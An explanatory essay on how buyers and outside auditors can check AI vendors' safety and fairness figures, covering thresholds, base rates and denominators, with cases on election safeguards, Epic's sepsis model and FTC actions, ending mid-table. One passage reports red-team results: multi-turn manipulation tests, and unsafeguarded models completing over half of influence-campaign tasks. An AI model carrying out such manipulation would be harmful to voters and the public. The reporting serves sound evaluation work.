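# Independent evaluation of AI vendors' safety and fairness claims: measurement methods, filters and thresholds

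## What a safety or fairness claim consists of

An AI system takes in a case, such as a message, a job application or a photograph of a face, and returns a judgement or text. Organisations buy such systems to screen applicants, moderate forums, answer customers and look for fraud. The sales material usually claims, for example, that the system is "99% accurate", has "no adverse impact" on any group of applicants or "blocks harmful requests". A safety claim concerns harm the system might cause or let through. A fairness claim compares how the system treats different groups. Either way, someone ran the system on a collection of cases and counted the results.

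The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system and makes the claim. The buyer is the organisation that procures the system and uses it on people or for its own work. An auditor is a person or body other than the vendor that tests the claim against evidence. But a company that sells a customer-service chatbot has often built it on another company's model, so a claim about the chatbot depends partly on tests that its seller never ran.

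Most published figures come from the vendor's own tests. The vendor knows the system best and can test it before anyone else sees it, but also wants to sell it. A buyer can test the system on its own cases, which no vendor has, but few buyers employ professional testers. An outside party can bring both expertise and independence. People who audit factories and management systems call these arrangements first-, second- and third-party audits. In a first-party audit, as ANSI, the American standards institute, explains, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit a customer examines its supplier, and in a third-party audit a body independent of both does the examination.

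A buyer who reads that a system "has undergone assurance" can't tell from the word alone who did the work, because researchers use it differently. Kim and Lai (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it for a review that is distinct from an audit and is done by a third party to prevent conflicts of interest. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a more apt name than "audit" when a product team checks its own product.

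*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, separates checking a vendor's claim from testing the system against criteria that do not depend on the claim. Suppose a vendor states that its filter catches 95% of threats. An auditor who checks the claim collects threats and counts how many the filter catches. An auditor with independent criteria might instead test whether the filter wrongly blocks one dialect more than another, which the vendor never mentioned. According to NTIA, checking the claim has practical advantages because it lends itself to a yes-or-no finding and consumer protection law often provides remedies against false claims. But a true claim can still be irrelevant, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, argues that auditors should be able to define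 the metrics themselves. How far they can do so depends on their access to the models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets that access and in what form.

### From a property to a published figure

Suppose a vendor wants to state how well its filter for online forums stops harmful messages. Harm can't be measured directly, so the vendor has to choose a property that it can count. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, describes this process using a scheme from social science with four parts: a background concept (everything people mean by "harmful"), a systematised concept (a written definition, say threats and incitement but not insults), a measurement instrument (the test messages and the rules for marking them) and the measurements themselves. Each part can fail to match the one before it. If the definition leaves out insults,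 a buyer whose forum suffers mainly from insults can't tell from a perfect score whether the filter would help.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, lack evidence of construct validity and are "largely useless, misleading". That seems too sweeping, since a crude test can still show that a new version does worse than the last one. But it is a fair warning to buyers who want to infer from a benchmark score that a product is safe.

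Once it has a definition, the vendor collects test cases. It can draw them from real traffic, pay people to write them or take a public benchmark, and the same filter may score differently on each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, covers this stage in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide advises them to write down what they are measuring before they run any tests, acknowledge what they have excluded, and approximate the conditions of real use. It also warns that a model may score higher on test questions that were in its training data than on new ones, a problem known as contamination.

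Someone then has to decide what counts as correct. For a filter, people label each test message as harmful or harmless, and they will disagree about some. For a chatbot, a grader (a person or, increasingly, another model) reads each reply and decides whether it counts as a failure. A lenient grader makes the product look safer. The guide advises evaluators to compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample.

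A filter, in the broad sense, is any step that removes cases or outputs, whether from training data, a test set, the running product or a published report. For example, a vendor may discard duplicates, messages on which the labellers disagreed, or runs that ended in a software error. Such removals are often sensible, but they can change the reported figure considerably. If a vendor finds 50 failures in 1,000 cases, its failure rate is 5%. If it then sets aside 30 of those failures as ambiguous, it can report 20 failures in 970 cases, or about 2%.

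The vendor also has to decide when the system acts. Many systems give each case a score, a number assigned before any decision, and act when the score exceeds a decision threshold. This threshold is separate from the pass mark, which is the test result at which someone declares the whole system safe or fair enough. Vendors usually try several settings before they choose one. If they try them on the same cases that supply the published figure, the chosen setting will suit those particular cases, and the figure will make the system look better than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" when evaluators adjust prompts and settings, and tells them to keep a separate set of cases for the final run.

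How a tester combines the results of repeated attempts can reverse the result. Language models vary from one attempt to the next, so a tester may send the same harmful request five times. Suppose the model refuses four times and complies once. Its average refusal rate is 80%. It passes if the tester goes by the majority of attempts, but fails if the tester asks whether a persistent user would get through. All three scoring methods are legitimate, but they measure different things.

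In the final step, the vendor publishes the claim, choosing which results to report and how much to disclose about the earlier steps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, groups the process into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST mentions procurement as one of the decisions that better reporting could inform. Both guides are limited to automated tests, and the international one does not cover how to interpret results. Even if a vendor follows every step carefully, a buyer still has to work out what the figure means for its own use.

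### A published figure, taken apart

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how well two of its Claude models followed the company's rules on election-related use. The test included 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, which the models should decline. The other 300 were legitimate requests, such as for help with campaign material, which the models should fulfill. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8%.

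If each prompt ran once, 99.8% means one failure in 600. A reader cannot tell from the combined figure whether Sonnet helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one, and those are very different failures for a buyer. Because the test is split evenly between harmful and legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would score 50%, as would one that agreed to everything, which is a good reason to include both kinds. But harmful requests do not make up half of ordinary use, so the average does not reflect performance in ordinary use.

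Anthropic published a second result alongside the first. In simulated multi-turn conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. The models were the same, but this test was harder and measured resistance to sustained manipulation rather than general compliance with the election rules. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both results, since it could have quoted only the 100% without saying anything false.

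The following month, an outside company, Forum AI, put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure pools four products, so it is not Claude's own error rate. More importantly, it does not contradict Anthropic's result, because Forum AI tested whether answers were true, while Anthropic's 600 prompts tested whether the model declined and complied when it should. A score of 100% on Anthropic's election safety test therefore does not mean that the model's election answers are accurate.

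### The model and the product

A claim also has to specify what it is about, and "the AI" is not precise enough. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers, laws and standards and finds the terms "model" and "system" muddled throughout. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act similarly treats a model as an essential part of an AI system that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

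In a commercial product, those further components can include standing instructions that accompany every conversation, filters on inputs and outputs, a search tool, and staff or software that watch for abuse. They can greatly change the result of a safety test. When Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting, its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place. Anthropic also tested models without the safeguards to learn what they were capable of, and Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks. A buyer needs to know which test more closely resembles the product it will receive, because a buyer that builds its own service on a model often writes its own instructions and may not get all the protections of the vendor's consumer app.

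Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case that raised the same distinction. The developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. The case suggests that good test results for a model offer limited assurance to developers who build on it.

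The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. Hosting companies sometimes compress a model to save money, or limit how much text it can take in, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record the provider, the settings and whether safeguards were on. A useful claim therefore covers a specific configuration, meaning the exact model version, instructions, filters and thresholds in force when someone tests or uses the system. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that audits of a model alone give the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities, while audits of the system and of the company's governance give broader and more durable coverage. The system matters more to most buyers because it is what their customers and applicants will encounter.

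### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose the forum filter receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that a test is meant to detect, is 1%. The filter gives every message a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold of 0.8. It catches 95 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
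|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of cases the filter should flag that it does flag, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases it should leave alone that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 95 plus 9,702 out of 10,000, or 97.97%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that should have been flagged. Only 95 of the 293 messages the filter flagged were harmful, so its precision is about a third, even though the other three figures look excellent.

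Accuracy is the least useful measure in this example. A filter that blocked nothing would be wrong about 100 messages and right about 9,900, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, which is higher than the working filter's. Google uses the same example of a useless model that scores 99% in its teaching material for developers, and advises against relying on accuracy when one class is rare.

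Whether a precision of one third is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged messages. If a moderator reads each one, reading 293 messages to find 95 harmful ones may be well worth the effort. If the filter deletes them automatically, it removes about two harmless messages for every harmful one.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

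$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}}$$

In a test with 300 harmful and 300 harmless messages, the proportions Anthropic used, the same filter would catch about 285 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag about 6 of the harmless ones. About 98% of its flags would be right, compared with 32% on the forum.

Some real base rates are far below 1%. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thinking, Cyber Daily reported. In a million messages, a detector with the forum filter's error rates (OpenAI's detector may be much better) would find 475 of those 500 and wrongly flag 19,990 others, so about one flag in 43 would be correct. Counting flags would put the rate at about 2%, forty times the true figure. OpenAI cautions that, with events this rare, small differences in measurement can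 greatly affect the numbers it reports.

The error rates hold only at the threshold used to measure them. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but misses more harm, and lowering it does the opposite. A vendor can reach a true-positive rate of 100% by flagging every message, so "catches 95% of harmful content" means little without the false-positive rate.

Fairness claims use the same counts, taken separately for each group. Suppose speakers of a majority dialect write 80% of the harmless messages, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of theirs and 6% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is 2%, but the minority's harmless messages are six times as likely to be flagged. In hiring, the usual comparison is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

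A vendor's brochure could therefore list the same filter's result on one day's messages as 95%, 97.97% or 2%, and the vendor would probably leave out the 32%. A buyer who receives any of these figures should ask how the vendor measured it, what the vendor filtered out and where the vendor set the threshold.

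## The case for testing by someone other than the vendor, and the case against

The argument for outside testing is that vendors benefit from reporting good results, and buyers usually cannot see how those results were produced. The buyer's own cases may also differ from those in the vendor's test, and the buyer may be held responsible if the system harms someone. Buyers therefore have good reason to want evidence from someone with no stake in the sale. Each step of this argument is plausible, but some are much better supported by evidence than others.

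A vendor that publishes a worse figure than its rivals risks losing sales, yet companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). There is some evidence that commercial interest affects what companies publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The developers' reports were often superficial, and their coverage of bias was declining. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help adoption or compliance. The comparison probably favours the outsiders, because the researchers limited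 their search for outside studies to peer-reviewed work but counted developers' blog posts and press releases.

A vendor's incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check its claims, but does not show that they are false. A vendor that wants its customers to renew also has an incentive to report accurate figures.

Most public documents don't show buyers how a figure was produced. They rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Paying customers may get more information. Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital software, gives customers access to the full details of how it developed its sepsis model, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Even so, hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their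 own patients, though they could learn more by doing so.

I think the strongest argument for outside testing is that the buyer's cases differ from the vendor's. This argument holds even if the vendor is honest and open, because no vendor can measure performance on patients, applicants or documents it has never seen.

The part of the argument about legal exposure has the least support. The clearest example is Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to watch for suspects in hundreds of stores. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the chain for five years from using the technology for surveillance. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. In this case the FTC acted against the company using the system, but it has also pursued vendors,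 so a buyer can't assume that either it or the vendor will carry all the liability.

### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each hospital patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

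Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

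For every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients (7%) had sepsis. The model flagged about 180 patients (18%), of whom about 22 (12%) had sepsis, and missed the other 48 patients with sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how the two sides defined sepsis. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. I think the Michigan figure is more useful to a hospital, since an alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating adds little.

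Epic responded that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also said they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward doctors and nurses. The threshold objection is fair with regard to false alarms, although the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. It can't explain the lower AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the patients with sepsis in the study, a share the researchers had presented as evidence against the model.

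A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), addressed the complaint about a hypothetical set-up by examining the alerts that staff actually received across 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. The hospitals used Epic's recommended threshold. Within Epic's recommended six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were right. The median warning time was zero minutes. Over the whole hospital stay, the model caught about 41% of cases and 31% of its alerts were right, but an alert that arrives after sepsis has begun is of little help.

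Epic released a second version of its sepsis predictor in 2022. It used a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals could tune it on their own records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside evidence largely confirmed the vendor's figure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, as reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same hospitals. Wong and Singh, two of the researchers behind the critical 2021 study, also worked on this one.

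The confirmation has limits. All four systems had tuned the model beforehand, so their results don't show how well the untuned version works. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour if no blood count was available yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Despite the good AUROC, most alerts were false. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, which was still roughly twice the old version's share.

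The figure also depends on how sepsis is defined and on what the tester counts. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

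*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of evaluating Epic's model. The usual method takes one score per patient: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. This gave 0.86, in line with Epic's claim. Checking hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, gave 0.62. Both figures are for the untuned version, and the drop was smaller at the hospitals that had tuned theirs.

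| Who tested | Version | AUROC | Alerts or flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | |
| University of Michigan | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | 1 | | 7.6% within six hours |
| Epic | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, three definitions | 2 | 0.85–0.94 | |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per patient | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
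| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | 2 | 0.62 | 4% |

The last column mixes different thresholds and time windows, so it gives only a rough idea of what staff would see.

Nearly all the testers worked at hospitals that used the model or had it running silently in the background. In ANSI's terms, these were mostly second-party audits, in which customers examine a supplier. The testers were independent of Epic and had the patient records needed to test accuracy.

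It's less clear how much the criticism achieved. The second version came out a year after the Michigan study and, according to Wong and colleagues, addressed earlier concerns about method, so outside testing may well have helped to improve the product. But Epic reported in August 2025, four years after the study appeared, that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### The FTC cases: Workado and IntelliVision

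Epic had evidence for its figure, even if outsiders disagreed with its definitions. In two other cases, the FTC alleged that vendors had made claims without adequate evidence. Both vendors settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text and advertised an accuracy of over 98% across all types of such text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify only academic text accurately, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time. A customer could have noticed this mismatch between the vendor's cases and their own by pasting in a few dozen texts of known origin.

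An outside figure needs the same scrutiny as a vendor's, even when a regulator quotes it. An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which may be too harsh. If the test consisted only of AI-generated text, as the agency's wording suggests, 53% is a true-positive rate. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would be far better than a coin toss. Neither the notice nor the press release gives a false-positive rate or the number of texts tested.

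The order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", and requires it to post a description of that evidence online. Workado also had to notify customers by email but not to refund them, so buyers that had relied on the 98% figure bore the cost.

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software to manufacturers, and its parent company built it into home security products. IntelliVision claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had been trained on millions of faces, and had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and that the company had used software to create variants of those images. The product was not among the hundred best algorithms in tests by NIST, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner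 Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). No single buyer could have produced that evidence, because a ranking requires running many vendors' products on the same images.

The software's false-positive and false-negative rates also differed substantially by sex and race. Ferguson, one of the agency's five commissioners, agreed that this made the claim of zero bias deceptive, but refused to define bias as a difference in error rates. People dispute what the word means, and some define it by the developers' intentions or diligence instead. He reasoned that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, the company needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give it. This helps buyers, because a vendor that leaves a fairness claim vague takes on more of the burden of proof.

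The FTC's consent order with IntelliVision requires "competent and reliable testing" to support the company's claims about accuracy, bias and resistance to spoofing. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* defines this as testing that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company also has to keep records of any information that contradicts its results. But the definition does not require the testers to be independent, so IntelliVision can still run the tests itself.

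We can't infer from these cases how often vendors exaggerate. The FTC chooses which companies to pursue, as do state authorities such as the Texas attorney general, who acted against Pieces Technologies over the error rate it advertised for its hospital software. Researchers may also tend to study products they already doubt. The cases do show that vendors can advertise a precise figure with little evidence for it, and that the authorities may act only after customers have paid.

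### Objections and replies

Vendors have a good argument that they know their systems better than outsiders do. The vendor knows which settings it recommends, what the training data contained and which weaknesses it has already found. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that internal evaluations benefit from access to this information and describes them as "more mature and robust" than independent ones. Reuel and colleagues add that only developers can report reliably on some matters, such as where their data came from or what a model cost to build. An outsider may also configure the product badly and then blame the vendor for the result, as Epic accused the Michigan researchers of doing.

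But many claims concern what a product does, and an outsider can check those without knowing how it works. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them in advance, put them to commercial legal research tools and reviewed the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The products have since changed, so those figures are out of date, but anyone with a subscription and some legal training could repeat the test. As for configuration errors, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual mistakes before an auditor reports, without influence over the conclusions. That seems sensible for smaller tests too.

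Industry groups object that the standards for external assessments are immature. In comments to NTIA, several of them, including the US Chamber of Commerce and BSA, which represents software companies, said that internal assessments were ready to use but external ones were not. Auditors also complain about the lack of standards. At the Stanford workshop, the researcher Deb Raji listed it among the barriers auditors face, along with the lack of protection against retaliation. Without agreed standards, two competent auditors can reach different results on the same product, and a vendor can reasonably ask why it should be bound by either.

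The sepsis studies support this, since a hospital could get anything from 0.85 to 0.94 from the same scores by switching definitions. But the vendor's own tests lack standards too, because the vendor also has to choose a definition. A second tester who makes different choices at least shows the buyer how much those choices matter, provided the tester discloses them. NTIA calls disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical, especially where benchmarks vary. Waiting for standards to settle would also leave the buyer with only the vendor's figure. Face recognition has done better, because NIST's common test lets buyers compare products.

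The amount of work independent testing takes is a harder objection to answer. The four-site sepsis study had sixteen authors and used months of patient records, and each health system had to approve the research. A small clinic can't run a study like that, and it can't simply assume the results apply to its own patients, because the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. If every buyer has to test for itself, hundreds of organisations will repeat much the same work, but an auditor paid by the vendor depends on the company it is judging.

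A check on a specific claim can cost far less than a full audit. Testing Workado's detector on a few dozen marketing texts would have raised doubts about it. Buyers can also share the cost of a common test and spend their own money only on testing what differs locally. Skipping the test can cost money too. With the first Epic model, staff at Michigan would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and a hospital pays for that time whether or not anyone measures it. I know of no good estimate that compares the cost of testing with the cost of skipping it, so for a low-stakes product it may be reasonable to rely on the vendor's evidence.

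Companies also fear that audits will expose trade secrets or help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much deeper audits than today's, concedes that many details about the most capable models are confidential for good reason. It proposes controlled access, much as companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and security testers. For example, an AI company could let a few members of the audit team read certain documents on its premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Confidentiality is less of a problem when testing ordinary accuracy claims. Wong and colleagues didn't need Epic's code to compare the model's scores with the hospitals' own records, and the hospitals did not share patient data even with one another.

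BSA told NTIA that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine their products less thoroughly and find fewer problems. NTIA agreed that such pressure may be counterproductive. But this objection applies only to forced publication, because an outsider can test a product without seeing the company's internal reviews. NTIA still concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

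A narrow audit can give false comfort, which is the objection I find most troubling. A buyer who distrusts a vendor's own claims may become less careful after seeing an auditor's name. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it.

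*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and how much confidence it deserves, and that findings lapse when the assumptions no longer hold. This would help, but only if buyers read more than the headline result. Tufts Medicine, the hospital network where Tuttle and colleagues worked, could truthfully have announced that independent researchers had confirmed an AUROC of 0.86, even though the same model would have produced 24 false alerts for every true one when each prediction was counted separately.

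## How the claimed property is measured

In Tuttle and colleagues' study, a sepsis model scored 0.86 when measured per patient and 0.62 when measured per prediction. Anyone who tests an AI system has to decide what to measure as a proxy for the property the buyer cares about, what to divide by, what to average over, and who judges whether an output is a failure. A vendor can make all four choices in good faith and still publish a misleading figure.

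### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known failure of a stand-in measure involved a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and others described it in *Science* in 2019, and *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) retells the case. The algorithm used each patient's predicted future cost of care as a stand-in for need, since sick people tend to cost more and cost records were available. But the US had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Selecting patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

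An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has good access to care and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has poor access and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the first patient as needier. Its error is zero for both patients, so comparing error rates between groups would not reveal the problem either. The problem appears only when someone compares the scores with a second measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses. Even that measure is imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses.

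Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to record who chose a system's objective, what alternatives that person considered, and why the stand-in measure represents the real goal. This information is easy to request and would have immediately exposed the use of cost as the stand-in.

The hiring-software vendor pymetrics has job applicants play online games and builds a model for each client's position. The model learns to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role from random profiles in pymetrics's database, so it uses resemblance to existing staff as a proxy for suitability. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses four years of pymetrics's recommendations but has no independent measure of how good the applicants were. It can therefore compare how often the models recommended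 each group, but cannot determine whether they recommended the right people.

### What the wrong answers are divided by

People who quote a rate often leave out its denominator. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy. The same article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also reported that Astra "hallucinates", meaning that it states falsehoods as fact, at a rate of 59%. Without knowing the denominator, a reader could easily conclude that Astra is wrong more often than right.

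The explanation lies in the definition, which appears on the page for the firm's test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, rather than how often it is wrong. Three invented models, each asked 100 questions, show the difference.

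| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12% |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 20% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Model B's hallucination rate is just over half of Model A's, but B gives more wrong answers. Model C has a perfect record even though it is useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same point about a model that always replies "I don't know". LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 8%.

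Model A is close to a real model, Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of Fable's answers were wrong. Fable failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate was roughly 57% (12/21), about the same as Astra's.

Such a measure is worth publishing because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued at the test's launch, marking schemes with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. The 60% matters to a law firm that would rather get no answer than an invented one. But a manager who wants to know how many answers staff will have to correct needs the 12%, and ideally the same count on the firm's own questions. The test measures what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents, according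 to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A product that looks things up may therefore do much better or fail in other ways.

The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* used the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. It defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reported 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, a model with 54% accuracy can have a hallucination rate of at most 46%. The 88% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrong.

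The choice of denominator can also change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5, gives two error rates for the same replies: the share of individual claims that were wrong, and the share of replies with at least one major wrong claim. These were 12.7% and 22.0% for the older model o3, and 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model's error rate was therefore 65% lower by the first measure and 78% lower by the second, and a vendor could advertise either figure. The two measures also rank o3 and GPT-4o differently. Slightly fewer of o3's claims were wrong (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of its replies contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). One likely reason is that o3 made more claims per reply, so each reply was more likely to contain an error. Chance could also explain gaps this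 small.

### Averages across jobs

The unit of averaging matters most for fairness claims, and hiring is where regulators have defined the calculation most precisely. The impact ratio is $s_g / s_m$, where $s_g$ is the share of a group's applicants who get through and $s_m$ is the share for the most-selected group. Under the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. This is the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant, which they check with a z-test:

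$$q = \frac{k_g + k_m}{n_g + n_m} \qquad z = \frac{s_m - s_g}{\sqrt{q\,(1-q)\,(n_g + n_m) / (n_g n_m)}}$$

Here $n_g$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, $k_g$ and $k_m$ are the numbers who are selected, and $q$ is the selection rate of both groups together. The denominator of the second fraction is the typical gap that chance would produce if the groups had the same true selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 means the observed gap is at least about twice that size, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

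Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, with 500 applicants from each of two groups for each job.

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 250 (50%) | 350 (70%) | 0.71 |
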